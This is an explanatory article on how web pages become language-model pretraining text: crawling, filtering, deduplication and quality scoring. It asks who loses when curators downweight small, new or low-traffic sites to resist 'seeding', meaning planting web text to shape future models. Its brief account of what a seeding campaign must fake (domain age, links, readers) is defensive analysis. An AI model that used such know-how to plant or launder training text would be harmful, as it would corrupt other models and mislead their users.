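# Who loses when curation downweights small, new and low-traffic websites

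## How web pages become training text, and why a site's size, age and traffic are used to judge it

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text on which developers first train a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of that text comes from the public web, and curation is the work of choosing, filtering and weighting it. Curators have long tried to keep out spam and boilerplate. They also have to deal with seeding, which means publishing web text to change what future models treat as true or how they behave. One defense is to give less weight to small, new or little-visited websites, because a seeding campaign is likely to start from such sites. Many honest sites also fit this description, and the rule's effect on them depends on how pages get into a corpus.

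### One page on its way into a corpus

Most open training datasets start with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a nonprofit has collected since 2008. Baack (2024) reports in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* that Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens (the word fragments a model reads) for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Some of the largest AI companies run their own crawlers instead, so outsiders learn how training data is curated mainly from projects that publish their methods.

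One of the fullest accounts is *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. It is a fair guide to the rest, since *FLUX* (2026), a paper on a competing pipeline, describes the core design of existing pipelines as largely homogeneous. Suppose, then, that the Olmo 3 procedure meets an essay on bluepenstrokes.com. This is a real site of personal creative writing and daily reflections, and Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, give it as an example of a host at the poorly connected edge of the web. (A host is one named address on the web, such as en.wikipedia.org.)

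Before the essay can become training text, a crawler has to fetch it. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) reports that each of Common Crawl's monthly archives holds 2 to 3 billion addresses. The crawler favors well-linked hosts, so it may fetch few pages from a site like this one, and no later filter can recover an essay it misses. Once the essay is fetched, extraction software strips out the page's code and keeps the text.

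Rule-based filters then measure crude features of each page. The Olmo 3 curators drop a page if its address contains a word from their blocklists for spam and adult content. They also drop it if the text is very short or very long, has too few letters and digits, or repeats itself heavily. They delete lines made up mostly of numbers or of stock phrases such as "read more", and discard the page if almost nothing remains. A last rule removes any page that has fewer than five sentences, or in which at least a fifth of the sentences look suspicious, for instance because many words are capitalized. An ordinary essay would pass these filters, but a four-sentence diary entry would be removed, and a poem with a refrain could fail the repetition rule.

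Language identification software guesses which language a page is in and gives the guess a confidence score. Olmo 3 requires a score of at least 0.65 for English. *CuraWeb* (2026), another recent English corpus, requires 0.5, and *Nemotron-CC* (2024), a corpus from the chipmaker NVIDIA, requires 0.3 and also uses a second language detector. An essay that mixes English with another language and scores 0.55 for English would fall below Olmo 3's threshold but above the other two.

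To remove duplicates, the curators compute a fingerprint of each text and keep one page per fingerprint. They then look for near-copies, pages whose sets of short word sequences overlap by about 80%, and keep whichever version the crawler fetched most recently. If a larger site reposts a small site's essay with a new header, and the crawler fetches the repost after the original, the curators keep the repost and discard the original. Finally, they delete long passages that recur across many pages, leaving at least one occurrence.

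A quality filter then scores the essay. A quality filter is any rule or classifier that scores pages so that curators can drop or downweight those with low scores. It is usually a small text classifier trained to distinguish a reference corpus, meaning text the curators treat as good, from ordinary web text. Many projects have used Wikipedia as the reference. Olmo 3 uses collections of questions and answers and of chatbot conversations, so a high score means roughly that a page is worded like a helpful explanation. An excellent reflective essay may therefore score badly. Baack reports the criticism that a classifier applied too aggressively favors pages that superficially resemble the reference text over good ones.

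The score then determines how often the essay appears in training. The curators sort pages into 24 topics and rank them by quality within each topic. On the report's sample curve, they discard the bottom 40% of each topic and include the top 5% seven times. The project had already gone from 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion by the end of deduplication, before any of this weighting.

The order of the steps varies. *CuraWeb* identifies the language before it deduplicates or applies a blocklist, while *Nemotron-CC* exempts pages from the rule-based filters if the classifier rates them highly. *Nemotron-CC* is therefore more likely to keep a well-written page with strange formatting.

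### What downweighting means

Every step above follows the same pattern, which *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) formalizes. A utility function gives each piece of text a number, and a selection mechanism turns that number into a count of how many times the text enters the dataset. A count of zero removes the text, one includes it once, and anything higher repeats it. Curators can also set a chance of inclusion, so a page with a 25% chance has an expected count of 0.25.

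Downweighting makes text from a source less likely to enter training, and removal is the extreme case. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, describes an early example of the milder form, a filter that favored pages with high classifier scores but was designed to let some unusual ones through. The difference between downweighting and removal matters a lot for an honest site, because a page with a weight of 0.25 still has some chance of teaching the model a fact that appears nowhere else.

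In published pipelines, the utility function almost always uses only the text. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) surveys the standard filters and finds that they use neither links nor other features of the host, except for blocklists of whole domains and collections of pages that social media users have shared. Through these shared pages, popularity affects filtering indirectly. Baack describes a filter whose reference corpus consisted of pages Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times, so the classifier learned to prefer text similar to what Reddit users like. Directly downweighting a site for its size, age or traffic would be an addition to these pipelines, and the published accounts give no sign that it is already common.

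### Small, new and low-traffic are different things

A small site has few pages, a new site has a recently registered domain, and a low-traffic site has few visitors. People conflate these properties because they often occur together, but a site can have one without the others, as these invented but ordinary examples show.

| Honest site | Pages | Domain registered | Visitors | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
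| Tide table for a busy harbor | 1 | 2001 | Thousands a day | Small only |
| Newspaper that has just changed its name and moved its archive | 200,000 | Last month | Thousands a day | New only |
| Local history society's transcribed parish records | 8,000 | 1998 | A handful a day | Low-traffic only |

Who loses depends on which of these properties a rule uses. An age rule would downweight the newspaper because it changed its name, but not the parish records. A traffic rule would downweight the parish records instead.

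The properties also differ in how easily a curator can observe them. A crawl gives a rough page count, though it undercounts sites that the crawler visited lightly. Public registries usually give a domain's registration date. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found dates for 87% of the domains in *CRED-1*, a dataset of 2,672 domains with known credibility problems. Traffic is harder to measure because only a site's owner sees the real visitor count. The usual substitute is Tranco, a public ranking of the million most popular domains, but only 26% of the *CRED-1* domains appear in it. A curator can infer only that the rest probably have low traffic.

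Links can be used to judge a site when other data is missing. Link centrality is a score for how well connected a site is in the network of web links, and a site with a low score is called peripheral. Common Crawl publishes two such scores with its maps of the web. PageRank gives a site credit for incoming links, and more credit when the linking site itself scores well. Harmonic centrality measures how close a site is to the sites that link to it, directly or through other sites. Each of those sites adds one divided by the number of links in the shortest chain, so ten sites one link away and a hundred sites two links away give a score of 10 + 50 = 60. Badoni and colleagues use a third score, betweenness, which reflects how often a host lies on the shortest path between two others. Facebook scores about 0.2, while the essay site scores about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ because almost none of these paths run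 through it.

There is some basis for using links to estimate traffic. *Bridging Social Media and Search Engines* (2024), a study of unreliable news domains, cites earlier work in which figures from a commercial link-data service closely tracked both PageRank and traffic estimates from rival services. But other sites' authors create links, and people who only read a site add none. A support group whose members arrive by word of mouth could have a large audience and almost no incoming links.

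Centrality does not measure quality either. Ostendorff compared it with the scores of ten text classifiers and found it a weak guide to which hosts have good pages, partly because both centrality and those scores vary with a site's language. For one widely used classifier, the relation between centrality and score was slightly negative across all hosts but slightly positive among English-language hosts.

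### Why a curator might distrust these sites

The argument for distrusting new, little-read sites is that one group can quickly and cheaply register many domains and fill them with text written by a language model. Those domains start with no history, incoming links or readers. The group has to wait for them to age, and has to earn, buy or fake the links and readers. Giving a site no weight until it has acquired these therefore makes planting text slower and more expensive, even when the text is fluent enough to pass every filter based only on wording.

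Work on web spam lends this some support. Ostendorff cites a 2007 study by Castillo and colleagues in which features of the link network identified spam better than content alone did. But spammers at the time built dense clusters of links to climb the search rankings, which made them easier to detect. A seeding campaign only needs a crawler to fetch its pages, so it may leave much less evidence in its links.

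Some proposals use a site's visibility or age to judge its reliability. *AutoPureData* (2024), a proposal for filtering fresh web text before training, flags every domain that a search engine has not indexed, on the assumption that search engines leave out unreliable domains. But a search engine may also leave out a site because it is two weeks old and nobody links to it. Loth and colleagues give age and traffic a weight of 5% each in a credibility score meant for browser warnings, not for training data. A domain's age score is its age in years divided by 20, capped at 1, so a one-year-old domain gets 0.05 whatever it publishes.

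Language models asked to rate websites can judge them the same way. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) gives examples from Llama, Meta's open model. Llama rated one new domain as not credible because it could find no track record. Media Bias/Fact Check, an organization that grades news sources, gave the domain a similar rating, but Llama's reasoning would apply to any new site. Llama also mislabeled witneygazette.com, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates highly, after guessing at its contents from the name.

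The evidence that a site's age and traffic indicate its honesty is weaker than their common use suggests. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) raises the possibility that lower-traffic domains are less reliable, but as a reason to investigate, not as a finding. The low-credibility domains in *CRED-1* had a median age of 14 years, and 56 of them ranked among the 10,000 most popular on the web. Loth and colleagues conclude that age is a poor signal of misinformation, unlike phishing, where domains tend to be recent. Their age figure probably overstates the point, because part of the dataset comes from a list first published in 2016, which naturally contains few young domains, and there is no comparison group of honest sites. The dataset also covers publishers who want human readers, and a campaign aimed at models could look quite different.

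### Counting the mistakes

Any such rule will downweight some legitimate sites and miss some seeded ones. As a made-up example, suppose a curator applies one to 10,000 sites, 100 of them seeded.

| | Seeded sites | Honest sites | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downweighted or removed | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Left alone | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of seeded sites in the pool before testing, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of seeded sites that the defense catches, here 80 in 100, or 80%. (Recall computed over documents instead of sites is different if a few seeded sites hold most of the planted text.) A false positive is an honest site that the defense removes or downweights, and the false positive rate is the share of honest sites this happens to, here 990 in 9,900, or 10%.

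In the table, 990 of the 1,070 penalized sites, about 93%, are honest, even though the false positive rate is only 10%. This is because the 10% is a share of all honest sites, which far outnumber the seeded ones. With only 10 seeded sites in the pool and the same rule, more than 99% of the penalized sites would be honest. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each seeded site would do and how much each honest one is worth, which is the subject of "How to choose a tolerable error rate".

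These rates don't distinguish a site whose weight falls by a tenth from one that disappears. They are also based on the number of sites, not the amount of text. If each of the 990 honest sites has 20 pages, the curator loses 19,800 pages, about a tenth of what the renamed newspaper alone would add. A curator who tracks only the total volume of text would hardly notice the loss.

### Who can lose

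The sites' writers are the most obvious losers, because their knowledge and style have less influence on the model. The communities they write for can lose as well. If the only detailed pages about a town, a rare disease or a minority language are on small, new or low-traffic sites, a model trained without them will contain less information about the people concerned, most of whom never published anything. Users may get worse answers on those subjects and have no way to tell why. The developer also ends up with a narrower corpus and perhaps a weaker model.

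Some publishers want AI companies to leave their work out of training data, so a rule that drops their sites suits them. But it doesn't help a reader who later asks the model a question that only those sites could have answered.

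## What crawling and standard filters already remove

In any given month, the crawler skips most of the sites it has discovered, and ordinary filters then discard most of the text it fetched. Penalizing small, new or little-visited sites to counter seeding adds to those losses.

### How Common Crawl chooses what to fetch

Common Crawl picks pages from a database of known addresses, which held about 25 billion in August 2023. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) reconstructs the process from interviews with the organization's director and its main crawl engineer, along with slides and mailing-list posts. Each domain has a harmonic centrality score, which affects whether the crawler visits it and how many of its pages the crawler takes. The crawler also adjusts each address's priority based on when it last fetched it, so that new addresses and those it hasn't fetched for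 a long time get a better chance. The threshold for inclusion changes each month to fill a quota, so a site's chances depend partly on how many better-connected pages are competing with it.

Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* gives the formula for this score, written here for incoming links:

H(v) = Σ 1/d(u, v)

Here d(u, v) is the length of the shortest chain of links from site u to site v. A site with no chain to v adds nothing.

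In an invented web of five sites, a history society links to a birdwatcher's blog, the blog links to a walking club, and the club links to a newspaper. The newspaper and the town council link to each other.

| Site | Sites that can reach it, with number of links | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Club 1, council 1, blog 2, society 3 | 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 2.83 |
| Council | Newspaper 1, club 2, blog 3, society 4 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08 |
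| Walking club | Blog 1, society 2 | 1 + 1/2 = 1.50 |
| Blog | Society 1 | 1.00 |
| History society | None | 0 |

The history society scores zero because no other site links to it, and its own outgoing link doesn't raise its score. If the blog linked back, the society's score would rise to 1. If the newspaper linked to it instead, the score would be 2.33, higher than the council's.

The effect is much larger on the real web. In the map that Common Crawl built from its crawls of May to July 2026, 30 million domains form a core in which every domain can reach every other by following links. If one of them links to a new site, all 30 million can reach that site. Assuming an average chain of five links, that link adds 6 million to the site's score. A thousand spam sites that nobody links to would add only 1,000 in total. This helps explain why Common Crawl considers the measure harder to game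 than PageRank. An honest site's score therefore depends mostly on whether any domain in the core links to it.

The map also includes links to images, fonts and pieces of code, so a domain can score well because other sites load files from it rather than because they recommend it.

Baack concludes that this method makes sites from digitally marginalized communities less likely to enter the archive. He infers this from how the ranking works and did not count any community's sites. The inference is reasonable, since a community whose sites mostly link to each other would look like the left-hand end of the invented chain. He also reports a bias toward English, partly because the crawler runs from the United States and multilingual sites tend to serve it their English pages. Common Crawl has since made language coverage a priority, and Skrenta (2026), in *Q2 2026 Update*, describes continuing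 work on underrepresented languages. Better language coverage would not by itself help a poorly linked site in English.

Common Crawl (2026) argues in a January post for search marketers that higher centrality leads to more frequent crawling, and so to a greater presence in training data. The link between crawl frequency and presence is weaker than it sounds, because curators remove duplicates. Fetching the same unchanged page ten times should not give it ten times the weight. A site with high centrality gains more from having more distinct pages in the archive.

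A later crawl may capture a page that an earlier one missed. Paris and colleagues model the web that Common Crawl samples as a well-linked core, which every crawl captures, and a changing outer shell, which each crawl captures only in part. Suppose a page in the shell survives from one crawl to the next with probability α, and each crawl fetches a fraction c of the shell. The page lasts α/(1 − α) crawls on average. With made-up values of 0.9 for α and 0.25 for c, it lasts nine crawls, and the crawler fetches it in about two of them. A developer who combines several years of crawls will therefore recover many pages that a single crawl missed, but some short-lived pages will disappear before the crawler reaches them.

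This two-part model fitted Common Crawl's data for 2020 to 2025 better than one that treated all sites alike, though a remaining mismatch suggested that sites within the shell also differ from one another. In the model, changes to crawling policy mainly affect the shell, so poorly linked sites have the most to gain or lose from them.

### How much of the known web goes unfetched

Common Crawl publishes a map of links for each rolling three-month period. The map includes sites that appear only in links and were not themselves crawled, so comparing it with a monthly crawl gives a rough idea of coverage. The table combines figures from Common Crawl's blog and its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Each map covers the three months ending with the crawl beside it.

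| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts with at least one fetched page | 45.5 million | 40.2 million |
| Hosts in the map | 288.6 million | 235.0 million |
| Share of hosts fetched | 16% | 17% |
| Domains with at least one fetched page | 37.1 million | 33.1 million |
| Domains in the map | 134.2 million | 119.7 million |
| Share of domains fetched | 28% | 28% |

In a typical month of 2026, the crawler took nothing from about 83% of the hosts it knew about and 72% of the domains. The August crawl reached 11% fewer domains than February's, although it held slightly more pages. Only 0.7 billion of the August crawl's 2.14 billion addresses were new to the archive, so about two-thirds were repeats. In 2023 the crawl engineer estimated that around half were repeats.

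The share of hosts that Common Crawl has never fetched is harder to establish. Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs May, June, and July 2026* (2026) reports that 178 million of 240.4 million hosts, or 74%, have no recorded links to other hosts. The crawler did not fetch some of these hosts, while others don't link elsewhere or returned only an error page. At most 74% of known hosts therefore went unfetched in those three months. Earlier crawls may have captured some of the unfetched hosts, and sites that nobody links to may not appear in the graph.

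The total number of hosts behind these percentages is also unstable. The map for June to August 2025 had 691.1 million hosts, almost three times as many as a year later, while the number of pages in the August crawl fell by only 12%. Many hosts evidently enter and leave the map with little effect on the text collected. Some are parked domains or other junk unwanted in a training corpus, so the 83% of hosts that were not fetched is not the share of legitimate sites lost.

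No better total is available. Behrendt (2022) asked the Common Crawl mailing list, *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh replied that the question has no answer, because servers generate pages on demand and the web is effectively unbounded. Sebastian Nagel, a Common Crawl engineer, had compared the centrality ranking with other public rankings but felt unable to say which was better. The other rankings were public only for their top million sites, and Common Crawl needs scores for many more.

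Coverage of a single site is also hard to measure. Common Crawl (2026) explains in a July post that its crawler identifies pages that rarely change and visits them less and less often. The local history society's parish records could be missing from this month's crawl because Common Crawl already has them from an earlier one. A curator who uses only recent crawls would still lose them.

Gaps also arise because some very well-connected sites, including the New York Times, block the crawler, a practice covered in "New sites and independent publishers".

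### A few domains supply most of the documents

Human selection of links can concentrate a corpus even more. OpenWebText, now mainly of historical interest, is a 2019 copy of the corpus behind GPT-2, built from pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, found that 1% of its 311,000 domains supplied 75% of its documents. The ten largest, led by the BBC and the Guardian, supplied more than 10%. By the paper's rounded figures, a domain in the top 1% contributed about 1,900 documents on average, and one in the other 99% about six.

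In *OpenWebMath* (2023), a similarly concentrated corpus of mathematical web pages, 100 of the 131,206 domains held 46% of the characters. Its curators inspected the largest domains by hand and removed some that were poor or off-topic. This uses reviewers' time efficiently, but it means that people rarely check the software's decisions about small sites.

Concentration in large sites does not by itself show that a selection rule was unfair, because large sites have more pages. But removing the smaller half of OpenWebText's domains would have shrunk the dataset by less than an eighth.

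Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for a current English corpus. The nearest recent figure is for other languages. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a corpus covering 1,868 language-script pairs, reports that Bible and Wikipedia sites supplied more than half the documents in 70% of them. For those languages, one more honest site could noticeably change a model's training data.

### How much text the filters discard

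*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) gives figures for the next stage, filtering. It applies five filters separately to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from a Common Crawl pool of 240 trillion. Two of the filters reproduce the recipes for the open training corpora RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline.

| Filter | What it keeps | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a classifier scores as sufficiently English | 28.2% |
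| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Pages with at least two uses of common English words such as "the" and "with" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb rules | Pages that pass the three filters above and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | What remains after deduplication and a quality classifier are added to the RefinedWeb rules | 2.1% |

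The first three filters overlap heavily, since a page in Finnish, for instance, would fail both the English filter and the stop-word filter. If the three acted independently, only 6.4% of the tokens would pass all of them (0.282 × 0.453 × 0.504), yet 13% pass the RefinedWeb rules, which include these filters and others. A penalty on small sites would also overlap with existing filters, so it could affect far fewer additional sites than it flags.

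The final step, from 13% to 2.1%, discards 84% of the text that had passed the rules. Much of the text removed across all the steps is duplicated, machine-generated or in another language, and the table doesn't show how much was honest writing worth keeping. Mohri and colleagues question filtering itself, since their largest models eventually did better when trained on unfiltered text (see "What the model and its users lose").

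Even a filter that ignores a site's size can be more likely to remove a small site entirely. Suppose each page has a 2.1% chance of surviving, independently of the others. A site with five pages then has about a 10% chance of keeping at least one, compared with 65% for a site with 50 pages and almost 100% for one with 500. The real gap is probably smaller, because pages from one site share a language and style and so tend to pass or fail together. But a large site can usually lose most of its pages and still be represented, while a one-page site, such as a tide table, disappears if that page is removed.

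*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that common quality rules, at their usual thresholds, removed substantial amounts of high-quality technical content. The model's developers therefore separated mathematics, code and science from the rest and filtered each differently, with no quality classifier for mathematics. This protects a small site about topology but not one about parish history, which stays in the general pool.

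In *CuraWeb*, rule-based filters removed pages fairly evenly across topics. Model-based filters then removed another 24.8% of documents, including a substantially higher share of those about online communities, games and reference, but barely affected religion. The figure for online communities may be relevant to small forums, but the topic also includes large ones.

### Links are a poor guide to good text

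Penalizing unlinked sites may do little to filter out low-quality pages. Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) found in *CRAW4LLM* that the number of links pointing to a page correlates poorly with the score DCLM's quality classifier gives its text. Ostendorff likewise found that a host's centrality is a weak guide to the quality of its pages.

The CRAW4LLM paper compares three simulated crawlers on a collection of 900 million English pages. One fetched the most-linked pages first, one chose pages at random, and the third, CRAW4LLM, prioritized pages by a classifier's scores. The researchers trained a small language model on the 20 million pages each crawler collected. On a set of 23 tasks where random guessing scores zero, the model trained on the most-linked pages scored 0.156, compared with 0.175 for the random crawl and 0.213 for CRAW4LLM. When the first two crawlers could fetch twice as many pages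 and keep the better half, the random crawl still scored higher than the most-linked crawl, at 0.196 versus 0.187.

The experiment is limited because it counted links to individual pages, whereas Common Crawl scores whole domains. Its pages also came from a commercial search engine's main index, which presumably already excluded much of the web's spam. Avoiding spam is Common Crawl's main reason for using centrality, so the simulation barely tested the main benefit of using links. But among the indexed pages, preferring well-linked ones produced worse training data than choosing at random. However well a penalty on poorly linked sites works against seeding, a curator would still have to judge the text.

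### The missing breakdown by site

No published study seems to report how many sites of each size, age or traffic level survive crawling and filtering. *CuraWeb* counts by topic, and Mohri and colleagues count tokens. *AboutMe* (2024) comes closer by using websites' self-descriptions to examine what filters remove.

A curator needs those survival rates to tell how much damage a seeding penalty would add. If, for example, the crawler fetched 28 of every 100 known domains and the filters left something from 14, a penalty that cut a tenth of the survivors would remove one or two more. That is few compared with the 86 already gone, but the penalty would fall mainly on poorly linked domains. Because the crawler has already favored well-linked domains, the poorly linked ones that survive could be the last remaining sources on their subjects.

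Much of the missing work would cost little. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, hosts an index of the April 2026 crawl, and counting over all 2.19 billion of its pages takes a few minutes and costs a few cents. A curator could group sites by page count, registration date and popularity rank, run the filters, and record what share of the sites in each group keep at least one page. The index's domain field treats all blogs on blogspot.com as one site, but counting by host would separate them.

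## How to test whether a filter favors affluent and mainstream sources

Testing whether a filter favors affluent and mainstream sources requires information about the people behind each site, which a web crawl does not record. Two studies obtained it, one from the addresses of schools and the other from websites' "About" pages. Both tested older filters, which developers used between about 2020 and 2023. Those filters judge a page only by its text, and neither study recorded sites' age or traffic, so the results don't show what a penalty on new or little-visited sites would do. A curator could test such a penalty with the same method.

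### The audit procedure

An auditor first links a sample of pages to information about their authors. The authors may have supplied it themselves, such as a job title, or it may be indirect, such as the typical home value in their area. The auditor then runs the filter on every page and compares the average score or survival rate of each group of authors. Finally, the auditor uses a regression to estimate how much of any gap remains between pages of the same length on the same topic.

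To see why this last step matters, suppose a filter scores every page about politics 0.5 and every page about food 0.1, regardless of who wrote it.

| | Pages about politics | Pages about food | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy town | 80 | 20 | 0.42 |
| Poor town | 20 | 80 | 0.18 |

An auditor who looked only at the overall averages might conclude that the filter penalizes the way people in the poor town write. Looking only within topics, the auditor would find no gap, even though the poor town loses far more of its pages. The overall comparison is needed to measure who loses, and the comparison within topics helps explain why and what to change. Here, a separate threshold for each topic would remove the gap, but training the classifier on more varied writing styles might not.

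Small groups make these comparisons unreliable, and "How to choose a tolerable error rate" covers how many sites an audit needs.

### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

Gururangan and colleagues carried out an audit of this kind in 2022, rebuilding GPT-3's quality filter from its published description. Their version is a classifier trained on 240 million words of ordinary Common Crawl text and 240 million words of reference text, taken in equal parts from Wikipedia, a large collection of books and OpenWebText. A page's quality score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the page belongs with the reference text. On text it had not seen in training, the classifier was right about 92% of the time.

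The researchers applied it to the websites of US high-school newspapers, which share a genre but come from very different places. They collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 schools published between 2010 and 2019. They used each school's ZIP code and county to look up census figures on home values, education and rural population, and took the school's size and type from a federal database.

Their main regression covers the 968 schools with suitable data. It predicts a school's average score by adding up contributions from each feature:

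score = constant + b₁ × rural share + b₂ × share of adults with a degree + b₃ × log₂(home value) + …

Because home value enters as a base-2 logarithm, b₃ is the change in score each time home values double.

| Feature | Coefficient | Change that adds about one percentage point to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Rural share of the county's population | −0.069 | 14 percentage points less rural |
| Share of local adults with a bachelor's degree | +0.059 | 17 percentage points more |
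| Median home value, per doubling | +0.010 | One doubling |
| Number of students, per doubling | +0.006 | Two doublings |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. For example, suppose one school has 400 students and is in a county that is 80% rural, where 15% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $100,000. Another has 1,600 students and is in a fully urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000. The regression predicts that the urban school's newspaper will score about 12 points higher. The difference in rural share accounts for 5.5 points, home values for 3, education for 2.7 and school size for 1.2.

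All the features together account for 14% of the variation in schools' average scores (R-squared = 0.14), so they poorly predict how any one newspaper will fare. A small average difference can still matter when a filter processes billions of pages, because it shifts the overall mix of text in one direction.

The evidence on wealth is weaker than the evidence on education. Adding each school's racial makeup to the regression reduced the coefficient for home value to 0.007, which was no longer statistically significant. Adding the county's Republican vote share instead reduced it to 0.003, and the rural share lost significance too. Education and school size remained significant in all three versions. These features are correlated, so a regression on 968 schools can't cleanly separate their effects. Public schools also scored 1.5 points higher than private ones with the other features held equal,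 which a simple preference for privilege would not easily explain.

The school regression also leaves out the articles' topic and length. A separate analysis of 10,000 opinion articles suggests that both matter a lot. Doubling an article's length went with a score about 9 points higher. Compared with articles about food, those on Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher, and those on sports about 25 points higher. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. So some of the gap between the two invented schools could arise because students at large urban schools write longer articles or write more about national politics. The rural students would lose out either way, but the study doesn't show how much of their loss comes from how they write and how much from what they write about.

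Gururangan and colleagues list other limits. The schools are not a random sample, since each had internet access and had chosen a particular website template. ZIP codes describe neighborhoods rather than the students who wrote the articles. The demographic figures come from one point in time, but the articles span a decade. The findings may not apply to other kinds of writing, such as social media. Separately, the GPT-3 curators let some low-scoring pages through, so a one-point gap in score does not mean a one-point gap in the chance of entering the corpus.

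### High scores did not indicate reliable news

A filter's preference for mainstream text might be justified if it kept out falsehoods. Gururangan and colleagues tested this on about 9,900 articles from news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets it rates as unreliable. They compared the filter's scores for the two groups using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. The difference was not significant (p = 0.085).

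With samples this large, any difference the test missed must have been small. By the standard formula for the test, a p-value of 0.085 implies that wherever a curator set the threshold, the shares of reliable and unreliable articles that passed would have differed by at most about two percentage points. The replica was therefore useless as a test of truth, at least for news, and would have done little to keep out false text planted in the style of a news report.

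The scores did not match other standards of good writing either. For 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the correlation between the quality score and the examiners' grade was only 0.12. The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored much higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer-winning nonfiction and novels, and even lower than a collection of self-published fiction.

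### Ten filters and ten million websites

The school study covered one filter and one genre, while the 2024 study *AboutMe* covered ten filters and 10.3 million websites. Its researchers searched 24 Common Crawl archives for English-language sites with an "About" page. They used each site's "About" page to learn about its creator, then ran the filters on a different page chosen at random from the same site.

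Software extracted four kinds of information from the "About" pages:

- the site's main topic, from 50 clusters of similar pages
- whether an individual or an organization ran the site
- the roles that individuals gave themselves, such as "teacher" or "mom"
- the country the page mentioned most often

These labels contain errors. A manual check found that the country was right for 91% of the sites that had one.

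Five of the filters score a page by its similarity to a reference corpus, including the GPT-3 replica from the school study. Another applies the rules DeepMind wrote for its 2021 model Gopher, which cover features such as length and repetition. The other four identify English. Because the filters use different scales, the researchers compared most of them under two policies, a strict one that keeps only the top 10% of pages and a lenient one that removes only the bottom 10%. If a group's pages scored no differently from the rest, the strict policy would keep 10% of them and the lenient policy would remove 10%.

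#### Topic and occupation

Topic had some of the largest effects. The Gopher rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but only 19% from sites about law, most often because a page was too short. Many low-scoring pages were product listings or seemed to communicate mainly through pictures. A text filter is likely to discard a photographer's portfolio for the same reason.

For each filter that produces a score, the researchers regressed the score on topic, length, region and type of creator. With the GPT-3 replica, news sites scored almost one standard deviation above sites about cleaning and repairs, while doubling a page's length added only 0.14 standard deviations. If that pattern held at any length, a cleaning company's page would have to be about 120 times as long as a news page to score the same. The regression accounted for only 12% of the variation in the replica's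 scores.

Personal blogs were common at both extremes. Under the strict policy, the replica kept 16% of pages from sites in the blog cluster, compared with an average of 10%. Under the lenient policy, it removed 16% of the cluster's pages. An essay on a site like bluepenstrokes.com could therefore do very well or very badly, and an average for all blogs would hide this.

Occupations followed a similar pattern to topics. The replica kept 38% of pages from news correspondents' sites under the strict policy and removed 33% of pages from home inspectors' sites under the lenient one. All five filters that use a reference corpus gave somewhat higher scores to people in more prestigious occupations, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.23. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation between occupations. Salary was less predictive, since only the Gopher rules and one of the five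 reference-corpus filters showed a significant relation to it. The salary and prestige figures come from the United States, but some of the sites do not.

#### Individuals did better than organizations

Overall, every filter favored individuals over organizations, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organizations can often afford editors. The Gopher rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organizations' pages. The gap was wider with the GPT-3 replica, which kept 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organizations' pages under the strict policy.

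Topic explains part of this, because businesses run most of the sites that sell products, and those sites score poorly. But individuals also tended to score higher than organizations within the same topic. This was true of every scoring filter except the one that used pages cited by Wikipedia as its reference corpus. Organizations' pages were shorter on average and contained more repetition, numbers and symbols.

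Individuals probably run smaller and less visited sites than organizations do, although *AboutMe* did not measure size or traffic. If so, a penalty based on either would disadvantage individuals' sites, which ordinary text filters treat relatively well.

#### Region mattered mainly to language detectors

One language detector, CLD2, removed pages from East Asian sites 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern European ones, partly because 29% of the East Asian sites were about industrial equipment, a low-scoring topic. But when the researchers controlled for topic and length, all four detectors still gave Asian sites lower scores than sites from any other continent.

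They found two causes in the text. The detectors sometimes mistook English for another language when it contained the names of local people, places or products. Other pages really were multilingual, for instance because they repeated the same information in Chinese. A page can therefore contain a complete English text and still fail a test for English. The study probably understates this problem, because it excluded pages with an English score of 0.5 or less before the audit.

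Quality filters showed a different pattern. In the regression for the GPT-3 replica, US sites score about 0.06 standard deviations below otherwise similar sites from Africa or Asia. The difference is tiny and in the opposite direction from what a simple Western bias would produce. It may not reflect how local people write, because some sites that mention a country address foreigners. For example, travel sites are the largest group of sites associated with North Africa.

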